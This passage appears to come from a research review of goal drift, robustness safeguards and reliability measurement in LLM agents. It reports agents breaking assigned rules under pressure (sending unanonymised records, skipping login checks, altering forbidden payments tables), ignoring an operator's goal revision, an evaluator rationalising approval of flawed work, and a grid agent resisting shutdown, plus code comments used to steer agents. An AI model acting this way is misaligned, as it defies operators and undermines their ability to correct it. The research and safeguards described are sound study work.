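These results are now mainly of historical interest. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking. They kept GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Their score describes the portfolio at step $t$, with $A_t$ for the money in aligned stocks, $M_t$ for the money in misaligned stocks and $B_t$ for the total budget:

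$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

A portfolio that is 70% aligned and 30% misaligned scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.3$. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the misaligned share. A portfolio held entirely in cash scores 0.5, so an agent that serves neither goal can get a middling score.

The 2025 score for actions adds up purchases over the run, so an early lapse still counts later. With the newer score, an agent that sells its misaligned stocks can bring its score back to zero, but the score no longer separates drift through action from drift through inaction.

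Menon and colleagues made the instructions even more explicit than the strong wording of 2025 by adding that the agent must keep its entire budget, including earlier investments, in the fastest-growing stocks. During 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit maximisation, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models showed zero or near-zero drift. This shows that the newer models can hold to a very clearly stated goal.

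All of these models now have successors, but a newer model can still lose track of a rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that agents sometimes stopped following earlier safety constraints when they resumed a task, with a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5.

### Taking over a drifting run

Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Each model received the history of that run and continued for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which had resisted the pressure from a clean start, generally moved further from the assigned goal. Thinking models resisted better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

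Such handoffs also happen in deployed systems, which switch models during a conversation because of upgrades or outages. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues found that even a single-turn handoff affected performance. Some of the problems after a takeover may therefore come from continuing another model's text, whether or not that model had drifted. Testing takeovers from a weaker agent that had kept to its goal would help measure this effect.

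Another version used a temporary goal. GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps minimising emissions and ten more in the phase that called for profits before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others put each new budget into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. Qwen3-235B did the same in a run of its own. It named two holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

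An agent that behaves this way can get a poor score. Suppose it inherits 30 equal budgets, all in misaligned stocks, and invests the next ten correctly without selling anything. Ignoring growth, 30 of the 40 budgets are still misaligned, so the score is 0.75. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions covered earlier investments. But the agent may have the right goal and have failed to undo earlier work, whereas an agent that keeps buying the wrong stocks is clearly pursuing a different goal. An experimenter could separate these cases by giving the new model the old conversation with a clean portfolio.

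The evidence also rests on few runs. Each stock-trading experiment used ten seeds, and a model that never drifts in ten runs could still drift in as many as 26% of runs, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Every takeover in the pressure test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so those results may depend on peculiarities of that run.

### The emergency room

To test whether the results depend on stock trading, Menon and colleagues had agents manage an emergency-room queue. The agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, while messages report deaths and threaten bad publicity. Critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. The drift score is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If the patients alternate, starting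 with an insured one, one pair is in the wrong order and the score is 0.25.

Most newer models drifted little over 45 steps of pressure. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. When the models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift, so recovery was much easier than in the stock simulation. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices, the length of the runs or the models' own values could explain this. The queue also clears on its own as doctors see patients, while a misaligned stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. With only five seeds per experiment, even a model that never drifted in these runs could have a true drift rate of up to 45%.

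In this test, an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue gets a worse score than one that leaves the patient at the back. A low score means the agent closely followed its assigned goal, so it is only as desirable as that goal.

### Coding agents and the values they favour

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more ordinary work. Each agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The system message contained a standing constraint that favoured one value over another. They used three pairs of values, with a constraint favouring each value in a pair.

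| Value pair | Constraint for the first value | Constraint for the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send complete user records to the analytics system | Anonymise every record |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the source code | Keep passwords out of the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

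The pressure comes from comments in the code, which range from a colleague's tip that most teams skip the extra login check to a notice about an external privacy audit. Saebo and colleagues tested each constraint with and without such comments, ten times each, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. A program searched the finished code for patterns that showed, for example, whether the agent had switched anonymisation on. Comparing runs with and without comments shows the effect of pressure, and comparing the two directions shows which value a model gives up more readily.

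GPT-5 mini followed a rule to send complete records when there were no hostile comments, but anonymised nearly all of them when comments argued for privacy. Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy. Both models almost always followed the opposite rule, to anonymise records, even when comments argued for utility. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, sending complete records despite a rule to anonymise them, and told the user it was doing so to preserve data for machine learning. In the efficiency test, GPT-5 mini began by relying on the earlier login check, as instructed, but by step 9 it was breaking this rule in every run. The other two models rarely broke it.

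Some of the apparent drift was probably incompetence. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the required passwords even without hostile comments, but a second language model, used to check for clear intent, did not classify these cases as deliberate.

Saebo and colleagues conclude that drift is asymmetric, because agents more readily abandon a rule that opposes a value they hold strongly. The results fit this explanation, but the comments in one direction may also have been more convincing. A warning that hard-coded passwords can leak is a better argument than a complaint that a login check takes 150 milliseconds. The audit notice also states that it takes effect immediately, and it forbids exactly what the system message requires. An agent that complies with the notice may favour privacy, or it may believe that the company has changed its policy.

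In either case, the practical risk is that anyone who can edit the code could steer the agent by inventing a security concern. With the migration agent, someone might claim in a comment beside the payments tables that outdated customer numbers break accounting rules.

### Why agents drift

Agents may drift because they copy patterns in their context, which is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. To test whether distance from the system message was enough to cause drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower than after a real temporary phase, so length alone explains little. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted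 most in the original test tended to drift most again.

Most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence makes no trades, so it gets the maximum drift score even without a rival goal. The test therefore supports the idea that agents copy, much as they do in self-conditioning, but doesn't show that they adopt a new goal.

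Agents' copying of their own earlier actions explains why a temporary goal is harder to handle than pressure. Under pressure, an agent can stay on course by repeating its choice from the first quarter, but after a temporary goal it must act differently from everything it has done so far. Copying may also partly explain the newer models' near-zero scores under pressure. But copying alone can't start a deviation. GPT-5 mini followed the rule early in the efficiency test, and copying that work would have kept it compliant.

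Ambiguous instructions could cause goal drift. Menon and colleagues compared takeovers with and without the sentence that told the agent to reconsider earlier investments. Adding it made GPT-5-mini consistently return to the profit goal, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash became marginally worse. In the coding study, the constraint files were about 100 to 300 lines long and included examples for individual modules. Agents still broke these explicit rules, so ambiguity can't account for all drift.

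A model might also give too little priority to the system message. Menon and colleagues tested this by giving models a system message that assigned a profit goal, then a user message that assigned an emissions goal, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system goal in every run. Qwen3-235B kept to it the next most often, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user, although they were among the models more resistant to drift in other experiments. Giving the system message priority may help the GPT models resist drift, but it predicts drift poorly in general.

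The fourth candidate explanation is prior preferences, and the strongest evidence for it comes from the coding study. Agents in the stock simulation also drifted further from profits towards lower emissions than the other way round, and messages that appealed to helpfulness or the avoidance of harm worked better than blunt demands. Arike and colleagues could not rule out that the difference in drift came from differences between the texts used in the two directions. But agents kept pursuing profits after a temporary profit goal ended, which is hard to explain by a preference for lower emissions and easy to explain by copying.

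These causes can act together. A persuasive comment or an unclear instruction may cause the first deviation, and the agent's own record may then sustain it. An experimenter could test this by removing the comment or clarifying the instruction after the first deviation, then checking whether the agent returns to its goal.

Asking the agent is a less reliable way to find the cause. In the 2025 study, agents' statements about their goals at the end of a run agreed well with their drift scores, but several newer models stated the right goal while their portfolios remained misaligned. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) also notes that an agent can deny that its position has changed while making different choices.

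An agent's stated reasons also depend on the role it plays. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, offered agents a small reward at each of 20 steps, or double the amount if they waited until the end. Agents took the early reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs. Those that gave in during the first few steps most often cited impulse or craving, while those that gave in later more often weighed costs and benefits. But agents playing a child cited craving in 53.8% of the runs where they gave in, compared with 18.7% for agents playing an older person, so an agent may just be giving a reason that suits its character.

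### Whether drift levels off

Drift need not keep growing as a run gets longer. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and goal. The measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. In one task, small and medium-sized open models rewrote a passage in three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. In another, they played customers with fixed aims in simulated shops and airlines. Over eight to ten turns, divergence fluctuated around a roughly constant level instead of climbing steadily.

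Dongre and colleagues estimated that level by relating the change in divergence to its current value $D_t$:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

At $D^*$ the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so $D^*$ is 20.4. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to come before falls. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a force that pulls the model back, but random fluctuation around a fixed average would alone produce a $b$ of about −1, because a more ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one. Four of their six estimates of $b$ lie between −0.9 and −1.3. A slow rise hidden in the noise would hardly change these figures over so few turns.

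Reminders of the goal reduced the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it slightly for the 70B version, from 14.8 to 15.7, so the benefit was less consistent than the paper claims.

The finding is compatible with the other experiments, since drift can stabilize at any level. Most newer models in the stock simulation showed almost no drift under pressure, while GPT-5 mini's violations in the efficiency test rose to the maximum possible. Even a low, stable rate can be too high for a rule like the ban on altering the payments tables, because a single violation means the migration has failed.

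### When an agent should change its goal

An agent that never changed its goal would pass every test of drift under pressure, but it would ignore the database administrator's authorised instruction to leave out closed accounts. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that persistence makes an agent useful on a project with setbacks, but one that persists no matter what will treat human correction as another obstacle. Menon and colleagues add that an agent with a harmful or deceptive goal is currently limited because it is bad at pursuing that goal for long, and that greater resistance to drift would remove this limit.

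*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains why an agent might resist correction without being told to. An agent that values only reaching a target on a grid does best by going straight there and refusing to shut down, since a shutdown would stop it from arriving. The paper proposes a replacement goal that favours the same actions but also has the agent accept updates sent through designated channels. In simple grid experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the new goal prevented this. A language model would still have to tell whether a notice came through a designated channel, and a false notice in its context can look much like a real one.

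Menon and colleagues tested whether agents accept a new goal, in an experiment they call goal reversal. An agent pursued profits for 15 steps, and then the experimenters rewrote the system message to make emissions its goal instead. They did not announce the change in the conversation, and outside messages now pushed towards profits. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the old one exceeded 0.8 over the next ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently failed. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The following table compares this test with the takeovers under pressure and the conflict between system and user messages.

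| Model | Returned to its goal after a takeover | Followed the system goal over the user's | Adopted the reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Not consistently | Rarely | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Rarely | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Not consistently | Sometimes | Usually |
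| Qwen3-235B | No | Mostly | No |

The GPT models distinguished best between authorised and unauthorised changes. With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a user who contradicted the operator but ignored the operator's own revision, which is the reverse of what authority requires. Timing may explain this, because the user's message came at the start, when the agent had no history to copy, while the operator's revision came after 15 steps of profit-seeking. The operator's revision was also silent, and announcing it might have worked better.

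*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how customer-service agents respond when customers openly change their requests, such as a bank customer who asks about recent transactions and then wants to dispute one. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of such changes without handing the customer to a human, compared with 79.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often continued with the old request for several turns. But an agent can acknowledge a new goal without achieving it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher overall task score than GPT-4o (69.9% against 59.5%) despite acknowledging fewer changes.

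## Trials of methods that make agents more robust

Developers can make an agent more robust by adding software around the model or by training the model itself. A trial of either method needs to compare the agent's performance on the same tasks with and without the change. Most trials report only how many tasks succeeded, which is limited evidence of whether the method protected the agent's plan, internal state or goals.

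### A second model that keeps notes

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for agents that overlook facts they already have. At every step, a second language model, the memory agent, reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own notes. It updates the notes, which cover stable facts, earlier attempts and progress. Then it either sends the acting agent a short reminder for its next step or sends nothing. In the migration, it could note the twelve unresolved records in batch 9 and mention them when the acting agent is about to report that it has finished.

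The method protects the agent's state and its standing constraints. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Working alone, the agent paid compensation. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

| Tasks | Acting model | Alone | With memory agent | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
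| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% | 2 |
| τ²-Bench (278 customer-service tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% | 19 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% | 7 |

The gains for Opus 4.6 are small enough that they could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 gained more, but Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in all these runs, so part of that gain may come from having a stronger model's help at every step.

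Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-Bench. The agent completed 170 tasks with the full method and 171 when the memory agent had to write a reminder at every step. It completed 169 when the memory agent kept no notes and only commented on recent messages, and the same number with Mem0, an ordinary memory store that retrieves relevant records. Wu and colleagues prefer the full method because it had the highest average when the airline, retail and telecom groups counted equally, but that average gives each airline task more than twice the weight of a retail or telecom task. The trial shows that extra help raised Sonnet's success rate, but gives little evidence about which part mattered.

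The method requires an additional call to a leading model at every memory step. It fails when the memory agent presents a guess too confidently or raises needless concerns. A weak memory agent can also reduce performance, as when an untrained Qwen3.5-27B lowered a larger Qwen model's average reward on terminal tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training, the same memory agent raised the reward to 0.734.

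### State outside the model

A harness can also keep the task's state in files and show the agent the current version. When *InfiAgent* (2026) replaced such files with compressed histories, agents covered less of their tasks and results varied more between runs, even with large context windows. The files added overhead and did not improve the model's reasoning. In *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), hiding the stored task records from the agent on 40 desktop tasks raised model calls by 23.8% and cost by 22.3%, and lowered the score for partly completed work to 44.62%.

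These records help only if they are accurate. If the migration agent writes "batches 1 to 24 complete" in a file, it loses the twelve records just as it did in the summary. *LongHorizon-Harness* therefore checks claims of completion before adding them to the task state. After a failure, the agent resumes from the last checked state instead of the failed history. The paper compares this harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running both on the same Qwen model. But the two harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the check.

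*MemTX* (2026) has stronger evidence about individual parts. Its harness holds new memories in a staging area until they pass a check. If a memory later proves false, the harness removes it and everything derived from it. Task success fell by about eleven percentage points without any one of the removal of derived material, the check for contradictions, or the rule that a memory inherits the permissions of its source. The full system still missed six cases. In four of them, a corrupted tool result led directly to an irreversible action before any memory had reached the check, so protecting the agent's state is not enough to protect the database it works on.

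### From a proposed change to commit or rollback

Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a bounded piece of an agent's work. The work commits, making its effects final, only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the harness rolls the effects back or compensates for them, for instance by sending a correction after a wrong notice.

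Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checks of this kind on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. One of their operations deletes a file that nothing else refers to. In the migration, the equivalent might be deleting one of the twelve unresolved records because it duplicates another customer record and has no orders.

1. The agent reads the record and proposes to delete it. The harness holds the proposal instead of carrying it out.
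2. The harness opens a transaction and locks the record. Any program that adds an order for this customer needs the same lock, so it has to wait.
3. The harness checks the conditions that make the deletion safe. Staff must still list the record as a duplicate, nobody may have deleted it already, and no order may refer to it.
4. If every condition holds, the database deletes the record, commits the transaction and releases the lock.
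5. If a condition fails, perhaps because the customer placed an order while the agent was deciding, the harness rolls the transaction back and the record stays as it was.
6. The harness tells the agent which condition failed and what the current value is. The agent can then revise its plan and keep the record.

The check protects the agent against acting on outdated state. To compare simpler versions, Zheng and colleagues had another program change the data at the worst moment, after the agent had read it but before the agent wrote.

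| Question checked at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes, all trials | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Has anything in the database changed? | 0% | 100% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 0% | 80% |
| Do the safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The experimenters made the action unsafe in 1,600 of 3,520 trials, so the 45.5% figure does not estimate how often real agents make unsafe writes. Comparing the checks is more useful. If a colleague corrects the duplicate record's telephone number, the record's version number changes, and the second-strictest check blocks the deletion even though it is still correct.

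The version check is also safer when the harness uses its own record of the version number instead of the number in the model's proposal. Relying on the model's number led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the harness used its own record. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, gave a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals.

These checks take well under a millisecond, but someone has to write the right conditions for every operation. The checks never caught five hazards that the conditions didn't cover. In one, another program added a reference to a file just as the agent was deleting it. Making the delete command search for references first did not help when the two operations overlapped, and all 100 deletions were unsafe. The shared lock in step 2 prevented all the unsafe deletions and raised the median time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31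 milliseconds.

An agent may retry an action after the harness blocks it. Small open models did so in 48.2% of cases when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, although every retry would have been unsafe. Naming the failed condition and its current value reduced the retry rate to 1.6%.

### Holding back a whole task

Some violations become visible only when several actions are considered together. In an example from *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a staff channel. Each action looks ordinary on its own. The paper's harness, also called Cordon, applies the agent's changes to a separate copy of its files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It then checks the changes and messages together against the user's intent, the agent's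 authority and the system's policy, and either releases them all or discards them all.

The same design could help with batch 35, where the migration agent altered the payments tables to get its records accepted. The harness would find the forbidden change before it took effect and discard it along with the batch. This enforces the assigned rules but doesn't correct the agent's goal, so the agent might try something similar in batch 36.

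Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows that would otherwise have ended in a violation, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon tracks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it stops other kinds. In a separate test, work resumed correctly after all 15 rollbacks with Cordon, compared with 12 of 15 for the best method based on Git, a standard tool for restoring earlier versions of files. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did no worse with Cordon. The mean time for the 45 workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the harness requested and received approval for risky effects.

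Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through it. Once it has released a notice to a customer, it can only record what happened and help with a correction.

### Checking and repairing the plan

In *As Expected?* (2026), an agent writes down what it expects to observe after each planned action. The harness carries out several actions without consulting the model again, compares the results with the expectations, and requests a new plan if they don't match. Without this check, the agent in one example continued with an outdated plan after picking up an object. For text, a numerical comparison of meaning worked about as well as using another language model and took fewer tokens. The comparison can be wrong, although a later check may still catch the problem. The method also depends on what the agent expects. The migration agent would have caught the outdated addresses only if it had expected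 finished batches to stay unchanged.

Repairing a plan can matter as much as checking it. *GAVEL* (2026) represents a robot's surroundings as a graph and uses a model of the robot's actions to test whether each step is possible. On instructions that combined several tasks, a language model alone completed 19.9%. Returning the detected errors to a language model raised this to 75.6%, while GAVEL's own repairs raised it to 92.6% and took about 12 seconds less planning time per instruction. With the small Qwen3-4B as planner, GAVEL raised success from 2.4% to 75.2% but increased planning time from 23 seconds to 35.

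Repairing a plan can introduce new errors, so *LOGIV* (2026) checks that the repaired plan still leads to the goal. Without this check, success on disturbed robot tasks fell from 60% to 57%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 episodes per setting. The share of cases in which the robot restored a broken condition fell more clearly, from 72% to 62%.

All these methods protect the plan, but a verifier would still approve a flawless plan for the wrong goal. The methods also require a description of what each action needs and does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded environments as manageable for current verifiers, and plans of 50 to more than 500 actions in open-ended settings as beyond them. The migration's 200 steps fall within the longer range, though their repetition would make the migration easier to check than most software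 projects of that length.

### Training on very long runs

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. They collected thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking. The runs were too long for the model's context, so they cut them into overlapping pieces and started each piece with the task description and the part of the run where the agent read the paper. They then trained the model to predict the actions in these pieces.

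In the second stage, the model attempted such tasks itself, and another language model graded its work. The researchers raised the time limit from two hours to four and then six. This made training feasible, since a complete task could take more than 12 hours.

On PaperBench, a test that scores attempts to reproduce 20 papers, the first stage raised the average score from 38.6 to 55.9. After this stage, the agent's average number of turns also rose from 115 to 733, and its running time rose from 1.5 to 8.9 hours. The second stage raised the average score to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 as the time limit grew.

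The scores don't show whether the model became more persistent or better at research, because it learned from a stronger model that scores 69.8 on PaperBench. A useful comparison would train the same base model on the same number of examples from short runs. The trial also didn't measure plan, state and goal separately. The training may have improved planning most, since the agent learned to keep working through a long project. But every training piece began with the task description, so the first stage gave the model no practice at keeping to a goal that was no longer in its context.

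The second stage produced small gains on other tasks. The model solved 314 of 500 software problems instead of 304, 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks instead of 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks instead of 15. It improved in several machine-learning competitions but lost a bronze-medal result in another.

### Better models or better harnesses

If training can improve long runs, stronger models might make much of the software around them, called a harness, unnecessary. A 2026 Anthropic report on its own harness for building applications gives some evidence for this. One agent wrote a specification, a second built the application in stages, and a third tested each stage by clicking through the result. For one request, a program for making video games, the harness cost more than 20 times as much as Claude Opus 4.5 working alone. The single agent's game did not respond to the player, while the harness's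 game was playable. The developer who built the harness also judged the results.

The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because it found real faults in the work and then produced reasons to approve it anyway. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks that the new model did reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. The developer kept the planning agent because the application had fewer features without it.

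In another self-reported case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic's engineers responded by clearing the context and starting a new agent with a written handover. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and the resets became "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes that a harness contains assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions go out of date.

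*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that stronger models may propose fewer invalid actions but will still need durable records, permissions and ways to recover, because their actions outlast any single context. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments. *MemTX* gives the argument some support, since better models did not reduce harm when the harness checked memories as they were written but had no staging area or cascading removal.

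The two sides are partly discussing different failures. A better model may no longer finish early, repeat failed commands or overlook a fact in its context. But even a better model can't know about a change that happened after it last looked. Without a check, Gemma4-31B made unsafe writes in 41.7% of the decisions that Zheng and colleagues tested in simulation, the same rate as the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better, at 38.5%, because it sometimes declined to act.

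An agent could reread the record just before writing. In tests with randomly timed changes, harnesses that did this made unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 66.0% for direct writes in one of the busiest settings. At 0.2%, an agent that writes 40,000 records would still make 80 unsafe writes. Preventing the rest requires the database to check and write as one operation. A strong model could implement that operation itself, but the safeguard would still be outside the model.

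Anthropic's engineers also keep some protections outside the model. Their harness writes every event to a permanent log, so a new copy can resume after a crash and the agent can look up what compaction removed. They store access credentials where code written by the model can't reach them, a safeguard that becomes more necessary as models become more capable. Giving the model weaker credentials would be simpler, but Anthropic notes that this assumes limits on what Claude could do with them.

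Records still need backups in case an agent deletes them, and notices still need to be checked before they go out, however good the model is. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues say that measuring how much of an agent's long-horizon ability comes from the model and how much from the harness is an open problem. A trial could address this by testing several generations of models with and without each safeguard, and by counting irreversible losses separately from failed tasks.

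## Reliability measured by repeating and perturbing tasks

Trials of safeguards usually report the share of tasks an agent completed, but agents with the same share can behave very differently. Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 database jobs. The first always completes the same 80 jobs and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of completing any job, so the jobs it fails vary from run to run. A single run would give both a success rate of about 80%.

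Repeating each job distinguishes the two agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the probability that $k$ separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The steady agent's pass^5 is 80%, because 80 of its 100 jobs succeed in all five runs and the rest never do. The variable agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, so its pass^5 is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. An older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in $k$ runs. The steady agent's pass@5 is still 80%, but the variable agent's is $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%.

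The variable agent is better if the company can check each finished job and undo failed attempts, because the company can rerun it until the job is right. If a failed attempt does permanent damage, the steady agent is safer, because staff can learn which 20 jobs to do themselves.

A tester never knows the true success rate, only that a task succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs. *τ-bench* therefore estimates

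$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, and with few runs this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

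Real agents fall between always solving the same tasks and having an equal chance of solving every task. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research, an agent built on GPT-4o solved 22.2% of tasks in single runs and 8.9% in all three of three runs. The second figure would have been 22.2% if the agent had always solved the same tasks, and 1.1% if it had had an equal chance on every task.

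A high pass^k on short tasks does not guarantee success on a long one. The steady agent has a pass^5 of 80%, but if a larger project combines five of the company's jobs at random, it completes only about a third of such projects, the same share as the variable agent. The difference is that the steady agent fails the same projects every time.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k measures only consistency, and adds altered inputs and tool failures to the repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

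The experiments used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and code, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The other 24 were left out because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Such errors distort measures of calibration as well as the success rate, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

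Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task, with the temperature (how randomly a model picks the next word) set to zero where the model allowed it. Results still varied, because rounding in the calculations can depend on details such as how busy the server is. Agents that run at higher temperatures could be less consistent than these tests suggest.

### Consistency

The main measure of consistency concerns whether repeated runs have the same outcome. If a task succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the variance of the outcomes is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which can never exceed one quarter. Outcome consistency is one minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

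$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{1/4} = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task can contribute the following values.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 |

The steady agent scores 1. The variable agent would score 0.36 with unlimited runs, but over five runs it averages 0.49, because about a third of its tasks happen to succeed every time. Even an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2.

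This formula corrects a mistake in the preprint. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula, which estimated the variance differently, gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper* used the old formula when it reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, so those scores are not comparable with the later ones.

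An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability. This makes the score misleading by itself. In the tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, avoids this problem by dividing pass^k by the success rate of a single run. With five runs, the steady agent scores 1 and the variable agent 0.41. The agent that always fails gets no score, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

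Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent used the same mix of actions in different runs and whether it took them in the same order. Princeton University's *Methodology* restricts this comparison to successful runs. Agents were much more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. The order can matter even when the outcome is right. If the migration agent sometimes logs a batch before checking it, a crash between the two steps leaves an unchecked batch in the log.

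### Faults, new formats and paraphrases

For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues disturb the task and compare accuracy with the undisturbed runs. With $\text{Acc}_0$ for accuracy under normal conditions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ for accuracy when tools fail,

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

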